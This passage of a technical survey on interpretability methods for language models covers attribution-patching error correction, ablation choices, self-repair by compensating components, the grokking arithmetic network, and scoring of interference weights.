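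Zhang and Wang use the score in a procedure they call "screen, flag, fix". The investigator scores every component by attribution patching, flags those with R above a threshold such as 0.3, and corrects only those. For large changes in activation, splitting δ into K equal steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each one is safer. The bound on the remaining error then falls in proportion to 1/K². In the example, if the remainder of 0.1 comes from a cubic term, two steps give an estimate of 1.075.

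In the task of working out who receives something, one attention head in GPT-2 small ranked 7th of 144 by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. The head's R was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Correcting scores with only the curvature of the component's own activation function takes less computation, but it is inaccurate. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger across three models, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature gave errors above 750%. Most of the measurement error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the change, so an investigator cannot find it by inspecting the component alone.

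With a threshold of 0.3, selective correction had these results:

| Model | Components flagged | Reduction in median error | Cancellation ratio of the omitted corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 7.0% | 10.1% | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.9% | 23.9% | 0.429 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.0% | 30.1% | 0.197 |

The flagged share is uncertain. In a separate test on 3,600 attention heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the same threshold flagged 40% of components. It caught 89% of the estimates off by more than half, but nearly two thirds of the flags were false alarms. Zhang and Wang do not reconcile the two flagged shares.

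The correction can also fail. In the same task of identifying the recipient, a single-step correction on Pythia-410M raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, because the activations changed too much for the expansion to be accurate. With five steps, the error was 18%. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 53% before correction and still 49% after five steps.

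R can mislead for the small scores in a tail because it divides by the estimate, so it becomes very large when the estimate is close to zero. A score of 0.001 with a correction of 0.002 has an R of 2, though the corrected effect is only 0.003, so the size of the correction is more informative than R for small scores. The single-step correction can also miss an effect when the output is completely flat at the starting point, because the slope and the curvature are both zero there. For the ReLU unit that starts 0.5 below its threshold and rises by 2, it adds nothing to the estimate of zero. Splitting the rise into five steps gives 1.2, against a true effect of 1.5, because the last three steps start above the threshold.

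Whether the method needs little computation also depends on how the investigator calculates the correction. Zhang and Wang describe a fast version that changes all the components together, computes one Hessian product and reads off each component's share. If this description is taken literally, each share includes the component's interactions with all the others. Suppose two components each change by 1, each has a second derivative of 0.2, and the cross-derivative between them is −0.5. Patched alone, each needs a correction of ½ × 0.2 = 0.1, but the joint product gives ½ × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.15, which has the wrong sign. An investigator who wants isolated effects should compare the fast corrections with a few calculated one component at a time.

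Zhang and Wang also report that their correction reduced the median error for attention heads in Pythia-410M by 77%, against 34% for the combined method of Kramár and colleagues. But Zhang and Wang had to reimplement that method, and they describe GradDrop, which is part of it, as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, while Kramár and colleagues define it as blocking one layer at a time. We can therefore learn little about GradDrop from the comparison.

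### Errors across a whole tail

The last column of the table is easy to misread. If cᵢ is the second-order correction for component i, Zhang and Wang define the cancellation ratio as

γ = |Σ cᵢ| / Σ |cᵢ|

where both sums run over the components that were not flagged. This has the form of a net-to-gross ratio, but its terms are omitted corrections and not contributions. In Gemma-2-2B, the low value of 0.197 means that leaving out those corrections changes the sum of the estimated effects much less than their sizes would suggest. It doesn't make any single score more accurate, and it is not evidence that the contributions themselves cancel. In Pythia-410M, at 0.641, most of the omitted corrections push the sum the same way.

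Errors with a shared sign are a problem because they can create a diffuse signal where none exists. If 400 components have no effect and each estimate is 0.005 too high, the tail appears to contribute 2 to the output. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components do share a sign. Their method, Guided-AP, uses this to correct the estimates:

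1. Rank the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a random sample from each group.
2. Subtract each estimate from the exact effect to find its error, and take the median error of the sample.
3. Add that median to the estimate of every component that has not been patched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget patching the components with the largest estimates.

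The method was tested on three layers of Gemma-2-9B, each with 14,336 neurons, using 256 exact measurements per layer. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that from using the same computing time only to patch the components with the largest estimates. A sample of 32 or 64 was enough to achieve most of this reduction.

In one of their controls, they patched only the components with the largest estimates and applied the median error of those components to the rest. This nearly doubled the average error on two of the three Gemma tasks. The errors of large components poorly predict the errors of small ones, so checking only the largest components reveals little about the accuracy of the tail.

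After correction, the errors on Gemma-2-9B added up to about 1% of the gross of the true effects. That is excellent for most purposes, but it may not be when the effects largely cancel. If the net is 7% of the gross, as in Oskin's median case for direct contributions, errors totalling 1% of the gross and all sharing a sign would shift the net by a seventh.

Errors also recur across prompts, so Zhang and colleagues learned a correction for each component from a few prompts and applied it to the rest. For factual prompts, this reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. But in one of those models, it increased the error by 52% on the task of identifying the recipient. They had measured each component mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and they think this biased the correction.

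Some components may still have large effects that every estimate misses. Kramár and colleagues set an upper limit on these effects by patching random subsets of the remaining components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average for those that don't. Suppose there are 10,000 components, each with a 3% chance of being in a subset, and 2,000 subsets whose effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each component is in about 60 subsets, so the standard error of the comparison is about 0.066. If the observed difference for a component is 0.02, we can be 95% confident that its effect is below about 0.13.

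The component with the largest difference sets the limit for the tail as a whole. Even if none of the 10,000 components had any effect, chance would typically produce a largest difference of about 0.26, which gives a limit of about 0.37. The method also assumes that patched components do not interact much. Such a limit is good evidence against a single large missed effect, but there could still be thousands of effects of 0.01 that add up. To test for these, the investigator would have to patch or remove the components together.

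### When attribution and patching disagree

A direct logit attribution score can be exact and still be a poor estimate of the patching effect, because it leaves out indirect effects. If a component adds 2 to the output and this causes a later layer to subtract 1.8, the component's attribution is 2 but its patching effect is 0.2.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the two measures in reward models, which developers use to score the quality of responses when training language models. A reward model outputs a single number, so its score is a sum of contributions, like a logit. For each of about 695 pairs of better and worse responses, Nadaf calculated every layer's direct contribution and separately patched activations between the two responses.

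The average rank correlation between attribution and patching effect was −0.256 in one model, Skywork, and −0.027 in another, ArmoRM. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods rank the components in the same order. Nadaf suggests, only as a plausible explanation, that other pathways compensate when a patch changes one component, and that a single output number allows more of this compensation. The ArmoRM result may also partly reflect how the library handles that model. ArmoRM produces 19 separate ratings and weights them differently for each prompt, but by default the library replaces this weighting with a plain average of the 19 directions.

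The two measures capture different things, so neither is wrong. But if an investigator chooses the tail by direct attribution and then claims that the model does not depend on it, these correlations are a strong reason to check the claim by patching. A small patching effect can also be misleading because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, patching gives less weight to a component when later ones compensate for the change.

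### Reading noise as structure

Methods meant to avoid missing real effects can report effects that don't exist. Kramár and colleagues found that a component's effect often changes sign between prompts, so they average the absolute values of the estimates. This stops real effects of opposite sign from cancelling, but it also stops errors from cancelling. If a component has no effect on any prompt and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, its average absolute score will be about 0.04, however many prompts the investigator uses. Patching reveals that such a score is false, but only if the investigator patches that component.

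Scores also depend on choices that have little to do with the behaviour under study. Méloux and colleagues, who recommend resampling the prompts, studied a gradient method called EAP-IG, which moves all activations gradually from one prompt's values to the other's and averages the slopes along the way. Zhang and Wang cite this study as evidence that results are unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change. In their own tests on GPT-2 small, the median error of attribution patching was 4.9% when the replacement activations came from another prompt and 13.2% when they were zeros. Before interpreting a small term, an investigator can repeat the analysis with a different replacement, a different output score and new prompts to see whether the term keeps its sign and approximate rank.

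Scores can be stable even if the network has learned nothing. An untrained network's weights are random but fixed, so each component will generally make some average contribution that repeats from one set of inputs to the next, and the tail could easily pass a split-half test. To check for this, the investigator can create, say, 99 networks with the same architecture and new random weights, and run the whole analysis on each, including the selection of the tail. If the trained network has a split-half correlation of 0.5 and the random ones range from 0.4 to 0.6, the architecture and the inputs are enough to explain the correlation. If the trained network's correlation is higher than all 99, the p-value is 0.01.

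Random networks differ from trained ones in many ways, including the typical size of their activations, so it is better to compare ratios and correlations than raw scores. Shuffling the entries within each of the trained network's weight matrices gives a closer comparison, because it changes only the arrangement of the weights and not their sizes. Passing this control shows that training produced the pattern, but the investigator's account of what the pattern does could still be wrong.

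A further control accounts for components that matter for almost everything. Suppose 20 components are said to specialise in naming countries, and their average patching effect on country prompts is 0.30. The control uses 20 components from the same layers whose effect on unrelated text is similar to theirs. If the control components average 0.27 on country prompts, only about 0.03 of the original effect is specific to countries.Comparing with 20 randomly picked components, which might average 0.05, would make the effect look much more specific than it is.

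### The checks in order of cost

The earlier checks take less compute because they use gradients or scores that the investigator already has, while the later ones need many runs of the model. The exact order depends on the number of layers and components.

| Check | Additional cost | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the stored scores for each prompt | No further runs | Averages that depend on a few prompts |
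| Recompute the attention softmax | Less than two forward passes per pair of prompts | Queries and keys in a flat region |
| Estimate the second-order correction | One more backward pass in the fast version, or one for each component | Slopes that change along the patch |
| Apply GradDrop | About one backward pass per layer | Paths that nearly cancel within one score |
| Patch a random sample of the tail | 32 to 64 forward passes per layer | Errors that share a sign |
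| Patch random subsets of the tail | One forward pass per subset, often thousands | A single large effect that the estimates missed |
| Patch every component | One forward pass per component and prompt | All error from using gradients |
| Repeat the analysis with other settings, random networks or matched components | Up to the full cost of the analysis each time | Patterns that come from the method, the architecture or general importance |

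## Removing the small terms, singly and together

Patching one component at a time shows what it does while the rest of the network is intact. An explanation that drops a tail drops hundreds of components at once, and the effect can differ greatly from the sum of the single effects. The investigator therefore has to remove the terms in several combinations:

| What the investigator removes | If the output changes a lot | If it hardly changes |
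|---|---|---|
| One tail term at a time | The term matters while everything else is intact | The term has little effect, or other components make up for its loss |
| The whole tail | The explanation leaves out something the output depends on | The tail has little effect, or its effects cancel |
| Everything except the tail | The tail cannot produce the behaviour by itself | The tail contains enough information to produce the behaviour without the large terms |
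| Only the positive terms, or only the negative ones | The tail contains opposing effects that balance | The signs of the scores do not correspond to real effects |
| Random sets with the same number of terms and the same gross | Removing that many components does damage whichever ones they are | A large change from another set of this size is specific to the terms in it |

### A tail that is inert only as a whole

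Suppose that the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 4 logits. The tail has 400 terms, of which 200 each add 0.05 to the lead and 200 each subtract 0.05. If the effects simply add up, the removals give these results:

| Removed | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| One positive term | 3.95 |
| The whole tail | 4 |
| Everything except the tail | 0 |
| The 200 positive terms | −6 |
| The 200 negative terms | 14 |
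| 200 tail terms chosen at random | Usually between 3 and 5 |

Removing the positive half of the tail puts the wrong answer far ahead, even though the first three results all suggest that the tail does nothing. Removing one of the random sets, which have the same number of terms and the same gross as either half, typically moves the lead by only about 0.5.

Before treating this as evidence of structure, the investigator has to choose the halves on one set of prompts and remove them on another, as with the re-signed sum in a split-half test. If the terms keep their signs, removing the same 200 terms lowers the lead by 10 on the new prompts too. If the signs are random and independent on every prompt, with either sign equally likely, the removal typically raises or lowers the lead by about 0.7, and the average change is zero. Even if the terms keep their signs, it is still safe to leave out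 the whole tail when predicting the output, but it would be wrong to say that its terms have no effect.

### What to put in a removed term's place

The value that replaces a component's output can determine the result of an ablation. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its value from another prompt picked at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares these methods and proposes optimal ablation, which uses the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones on average.

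Suppose a component adds 2 to a logit on half of all prompts and 3 on the other half. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 2.5 on average. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 2.5, which changes the logit by only 0.5. Resample ablation changes it by 1 half the time. An investigator might therefore count the component as large under zero ablation but small under mean ablation. Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on the component's output at all, while mean ablation tests whether it depends on how that output varies with the prompt.

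Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing adds false information, so that later layers compute as if the prompt were different or receive a conflicting mixture that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use values that don't depend on the prompt, so they delete the same information, and any difference in the damage they do must come from spoofing.

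They measured this in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11% of the loss that zero ablation caused, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance therefore came from the replacement value. But optimal ablation is also the most lenient test of whether a tail is inert, because it chooses the constants that do the least damage. An investigator who tunes hundreds of constants should measure the damage on prompts not used in the tuning.

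An ablation can also do more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, use pairs of prompts, such as a true statement and a false version of it, and put every replacement value on a single scale. If the component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on its partner, m is the midpoint between them and v is the replacement value, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

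A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 substitutes the other prompt's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing the 3 with zero gives a dose of −2, which inserts the opposite signal at twice its natural strength. Replacing it with a dataset average of 2.5 gives a dose of 0.5, which removes only half of the signal. Neither replacement tests how the model behaves without the signal.

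These problems get worse as the investigator removes more components. Hundreds of replacement values can each be ordinary and still form a combination that no real prompt produces. Removing many components also changes the factor used in the rescaling step before the output. If zeroing the tail halves the length of the final vector, the rescaling doubles everything that is left, and a contribution of 3 to a logit becomes 6. The investigator can avoid this by reusing the scale from the original run in the ablated one. Ablating random sets of the same size and gross also shows how much damage to expect from removing that many components.

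### Opposite effects on different prompts

An average over prompts can hide effects that are large on every prompt. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris mention the exclusive-or function in an essay on how components interact. This function outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If the first input is 0, changing the second from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1. If the first input is 1, the same change lowers it by 1. Averaged over the two cases, the effect is zero, although the output depends on the second input in both.

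Removing a tail of small terms can also lower accuracy without changing the average lead. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2 on every prompt, and removing the tail lowers the lead by 3 on half of the prompts and raises it by 3 on the rest. The average lead is still 2, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Average loss can also hide effects if a removal helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

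The investigator can prevent this by averaging the absolute change in the lead. This is safer here than with attribution patching, because an exact ablation with a fixed replacement value has no estimation error. Another option is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is never negative. If the average change is near zero but the average absolute change is large, the next step is to find out what distinguishes the prompts on which the tail helps from those on which it hurts.

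### A tail that was noise

The clearest case of small terms that were noise comes from a network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these pairs but learned to answer the rest only much later, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

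The finished network represents numbers as waves. For inputs a and b, the logit of a candidate answer c is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every wave reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer. At an answer that is wrong by 8, the wave with k = 14 still has the value 0.998, so it barely separates the two answers. But the wave with k = 35 is −0.990 there, and the two waves nearly cancel. The large terms in this explanation thus depend on cancellation to rule out wrong answers.

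Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform to rewrite the logits for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves, then deleted the tail, which is everything except the 40 components belonging to the key frequencies. The loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. On four more networks with different random starting weights, deleting the tail reduced the loss by 70% to 74%. Keeping only the tail raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

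Filtering the final logits doesn't alter the network's internal computation. Nanda and colleagues also tested that computation by restricting the MLP activations to the waves that their explanation predicts, and the loss fell by 77%.

These improvements are tiny in absolute terms because the network was already almost certain of the right answer. The same paper treats a connection that bypasses the MLP as unimportant, even though replacing it with its mean tripled the loss and replacing it with zero nearly quadrupled it. By that standard, a 70% reduction is unimportant too. The case is strong mainly because the two removals give such different results. The network does at least as well without the tail, but does worse than guessing with only the tail.

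The result holds only for the finished network. To see how the frequencies' roles changed during training, Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies at each stage and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, this loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the remaining frequencies, which later became a useless tail, were storing the memorised answers. On pairs the network had not seen, these stored answers made its predictions worse. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, describes the general method as hampered by "noise" from the memorising method until training removes it.

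Other networks trained on the task had less distinct tails, including some trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Nanda and colleagues used the Gini coefficient to measure how strongly each network's embedding concentrates on a few frequencies. The coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few dominate. It was 0.19 to 0.26 with dropout and 0.55 to 0.80 with weight decay, which penalises large weights. In the networks with the mildest dropout, the key frequencies explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed more training and that dropout requires redundancy.

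The main network also has two attention heads, out of four, whose cancellation is useful. Their attention to the first number varies by almost exactly opposite amounts, and they copy nearly identical information from it. The variations therefore cancel, leaving a steady contribution that strengthens the key frequencies. Ablating just one head would leave the other's variation uncancelled.

### Components that compensate

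Removing a component can also change what later components do. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token that is currently most likely. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so it does not depend on dropout.

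The best-studied examples come from GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model predicts "John", mainly because three attention heads, the name movers, copy that name to the output. Other heads, the backup name movers, do much of the copying only when the name movers are missing. If an investigator ablates the backups one at a time while the name movers are intact, the backups can look like part of the tail of small terms.

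*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how easily one can miss backup heads. It ranks the 141 heads other than the three name movers by their effects and checks how well the ranking identifies the eight known backups. When the effects came from ablating each head alone in the intact model, a backup outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 60% of the time (chance is 50%). When heads were ranked by how much their effects grew after the name movers were removed, the figure rose to 94%.

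Other heads compensate because there is less for them to suppress. McDougall and colleagues, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), studied heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of a token the model is already predicting, if that token appeared earlier in the text. Ablating the name movers weakens the prediction, so these negative heads suppress it less. In an invented example, the name movers add 6 to the lead of "John", the negative heads subtract 3 and the backups add 0.5, so the lead is 3.5. After the name movers are ablated, the negative heads subtract only 1 and the backups add 2, so the lead is 1. It has fallen by 2.5, although the name movers had contributed 6.

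The later heads have made up for 3.5 of the loss, and the negative heads contributed 2 of that, or 57%. In the real model, McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair to two negative heads. The backup heads work differently. The name movers' output makes them attend less to the names, so ablating the name movers restores that attention. The denominator of these percentages is the net change over all later components, so if some components moved against the repair, the others' shares could add up to more than 100%.

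Self-repair also occurs outside this task. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. They compared the change in the logit with the change in the head's direct effect. If the direct effect falls by 2 and the logit by only 1.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.8. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, and this pattern held across model sizes and families. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a late head does little.

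Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it largely reflects opposition that is already present before any ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true, found one or two neurons in each (the core) that carried slightly more than half of the verdict, and varied the dose applied to them. They then measured how much later components contributed to the verdict. Between doses of −1 and 1, a component's contribution was close to a straight line:

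contribution = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.1 and γ is −0.4. In the intact model, where λ is 1, the component opposes the verdict by 0.3. With the core's signal removed, it supports the verdict by 0.1, and with the signal reversed, by 0.5. The component follows the same line throughout, though an investigator who compared only the first two values might think it had switched on to repair the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. In one of their models, a neuron went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 to supporting it by 3.9 as they weakened and then reversed the core's signal.

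They tested 81 neurons and other directions whose weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false". Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the response at other doses, typically to within 9% of its range. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

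This is good evidence that much compensation is proportional and continuous. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, since a backup head and a copy-suppressing head can both follow a straight line while doing different things. The proportion of counterweights also depends on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions. In the intact model, a counterweight appears as a term that opposes the answer. If it is small, someone examining the tail may drop it as noise, even though it changes systematically with one of the large terms.

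### Comparing single with joint removals

Single and joint removals can distinguish compensation from a coincidence of signs. In this invented example, each number is the change in a logit after the removal, and the last column is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

| Relationship | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 2 and B independently subtracts 1.8 | −2 | +1.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
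| A adds 2 and B erases 90% of it | −0.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| A adds 3 and B adds 2 only if A is missing | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The first two pairs make the same contributions in the intact model, 2 and −1.8, so direct logit attribution does not distinguish them. Removing A does, because B's −1.8 remains if B is independent of A and disappears if B erases what A writes. Janiak and colleagues found heads that remove an earlier head's output, and these belong in the second row.

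Redundancy can hide even large effects when components are removed one at a time. MacLeod and colleagues describe a classifier that decides whether a sentence is French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word hardly changes the result, but replacing every word does. They recommend comparing the effect of removing a group of components together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A difference proves that the components interact, though it doesn't show which ones. If there is no difference, either the components don't interact or their interactions cancel.

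Interactions can cancel with as few as four components. Suppose that A and B each add 3 to a logit on their own but still only 3 together, while C and D add 3 only if both are present. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, and removing C or D alone lowers the logit by 3, so the single effects add up to −6. Removing all four also lowers the logit by 6. The totals match because the interaction between A and B (−3) cancels the one between C and D (+3). Investigators can find such cases by comparing the summed and joint effects within smaller groups. In a large tail, testing random groups is usually more practical than testing every pair.

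A stricter requirement is that removing any subset of the tail should preserve the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* because two components that cancel can look unimportant when removed together, although removing either one changes the output. Their method splits a model's weight matrices into simple components and learns to predict which ones matter at each token. It trains the decomposition so that those predicted not to matter can be weakened or removed in any combination.

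They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use overall, but only about 205 at a given token. The original model's loss was 2.71. Removing every part with a predicted importance of zero raised it to 2.94, and weakening the unimportant parts by random amounts raised it to 2.84. An adversary, an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging combination, produced a very different result:

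| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random and complete removals thus missed combinations that destroyed the model's behaviour. But requiring a tail to withstand every possible search would be too strict. In the example with 400 terms, the most damaging subset is the positive half, and an adversary could find such a half on any single prompt even if the signs were random. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary share its choices across a batch of 128 text sequences, and they say complete robustness would not necessarily be desirable. The investigator can also test the most damaging subset on fresh prompts.

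### Small circuits that perform well but mislead

Which components are removed matters most when an algorithm chooses them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights were zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected units) that could reach a target loss with every other unit fixed at its mean activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar overall loss.

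Gao and colleagues also checked that removing the circuit's own units severely harmed performance. One circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging over the text, which led to the prediction that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did make mistakes on long lists.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori replicated the main results with models trained on simple stories, but found that the pruned circuits could work differently from the original models. In one test, Drori used the pruning algorithm to find a circuit for a nonsense task, completing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10. Pruning also changed what some units did. One responded positively to male names in the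 original model but negatively to female names in the pruned one. In a pruned pronoun circuit, a head that normally attends strongly to the name attended equally to every token.

The pruned circuits failed most clearly on new prompts. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should choose the pronoun that matches the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The original model was right 81% of the time on such prompts.

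A commenter on Drori's post suggests that, in a large network, a pruning algorithm can choose important units to remove whose effects cancel in just the way needed to give the right answer. The removed set then looks inert, as in the example with 400 terms, but only because the algorithm selected it for that result. The final rescaling may also contribute, by magnifying the small amount that a small circuit writes in the direction of the correct answer. When Drori kept the original scale, circuits with the same loss were much larger. They generalised better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so changes in scale are at most part of the explanation.

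Drori criticizes the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether sparse training is useful. The criticism also applies less directly to the circuits Gao and colleagues published, because Drori set removed units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than setting them to their means. Drori thinks mean ablation might have been more faithful, but with it the circuit needed about 100 units just to match a pronoun to a name. As a remedy, the commenter proposes letting an adversary restore some of the removed units. If the circuit works only when all the removed units are missing, some of them probably have effects that cancel.

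## Scoring each term by its effect on the output and the loss

Removing groups of terms shows whether a tail matters, but not what each term does. In a small enough model, an investigator can score each term by how much it changes the output and by whether that change makes the predictions better or worse. The two main studies of interference weights used such scores, first in an artificial network where the correct weights are known and then in a trained transformer.

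### Interference weights in a toy model

Olah and colleagues trained a network to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. An ideal network would connect each feature only to itself, so any virtual weight between two different features is interference caused by the compression. They then trained a second copy from a different random initialization. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

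In that network the useful weights are easy to find because they are the largest. In a harder version, the network has to imitate y = ReLU(Ax + v) while passing its 128 inputs through only 16 dimensions. A is a known 128 × 128 matrix, and about 205 of its 16,384 entries are nonzero. Olah and colleagues had to search for settings in which useful and interference weights overlapped in size, and some of the resemblance to real models disappeared when they trained the network to convergence.

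As a reference, they removed each weight on its own and counted it as real if the loss rose by more than 0.0001. They then checked how well four cheaper scores could find the real weights:

- the size of the weight
- its expected attribution, which multiplies the weight by the source's average activity while the target is active
- a version of expected attribution that gives more influence to cases where the target is strongly active
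- how often the source and target are active together

Real weights differ greatly in importance, and the scores that take little compute looked much more promising when Olah and colleagues judged them by how much of the loss reduction they recovered instead of by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues describe all of this as preliminary and deserving of low confidence.

The features in these networks were also independent, which makes interference look more like noise than it may be in practice. In another test, Olah and colleagues used two groups of features that never occur together, and some of the weights between the groups became very large and negative. Such a weight adds little to the loss, because it only pushes down a reading that should be zero anyway. Between related features, such as "December" and "Christmas" in the autoencoders that Prieto and colleagues trained,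 overlap can add to the signal. An ideal network without compression would not have a weight that comes from this overlap, but removing it would raise the loss.

### A transformer with 331 million virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the same idea to the model that completes ACETYLCHOLINE. This model has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP units and a context of 1,024 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out the usual rescaling steps, so each direct connection is a product of matrices that stays the same in every context.

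With 4,096 transcoder features in place of the MLP units, and 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions as inputs, there are six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to logits | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to logits, for each head | 83.9 million |
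| Attended token or position to features, for each head | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set a head's attention | 104.9 million |

Together with the transcoder's error term, these weights reproduce the transformer's output exactly. The error term has no score, so the results don't show whether it matters. No one can remove a virtual weight from the original transformer by editing its parameters, because each parameter contributes to many virtual weights. The scores therefore apply to an expanded description of the model.

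### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output distribution. Consider a weight w from a source with activity s to the logit of token j. It adds sw to that logit, so removing it subtracts sw. More generally, if a removal subtracts aᵢ from the logit of each token i, and the model gave that token probability pᵢ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

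KL = Σ pᵢaᵢ + log Σ pᵢe^(−aᵢ) ≈ ½ × [the variance of a under p]

The approximation keeps terms up to the second order in a. For a weight that targets one logit, only aⱼ = sw differs from zero, and its variance is (sw)² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ). Averaging over the text gives

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of [s² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

A large weight can therefore have little effect if its source is rarely active, or if its target is almost impossible or almost certain whenever the source is active.

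Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed, so it is positive for a weight that improves the predictions. The loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, in units called nats. Removing the weight changes it by

log(1 − pⱼ(1 − e^(−sw))) + [sw, if j is the correct token]

For a positive weight, the first part is negative, because the removal frees probability for all the other tokens. The second part is the increase in loss from lowering the correct token's logit.

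As an invented example, suppose a weight of 0.5 connects the current token X to the candidate Y. X appears at one position in 1,000, and the model then always gives Y a probability of 0.1. The source activity is 1 when X is present, so the effectiveness is

½ × 0.5² × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token

For helpfulness, the first part of the formula is log(1 − 0.1 × 0.393) ≈ −0.040, and the second adds 0.5 whenever Y is correct. The result depends on how often that happens:

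| How often Y follows X | Change in loss per appearance of X | Helpfulness per token |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −0.040 | −4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10% | +0.010 | +1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | +0.060 | +6.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The effectiveness is the same in all four rows, so we cannot tell from it whether the weight helps or harms. In the 10% row, where the model's probability matches the true frequency, helpfulness equals the exact KL divergence and cannot be negative. A positive weight harms only if the model already gives the weight's target too much probability.

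Training cannot simply set a harmful virtual weight to zero, because it can adjust only the 2.9 million shared parameters.

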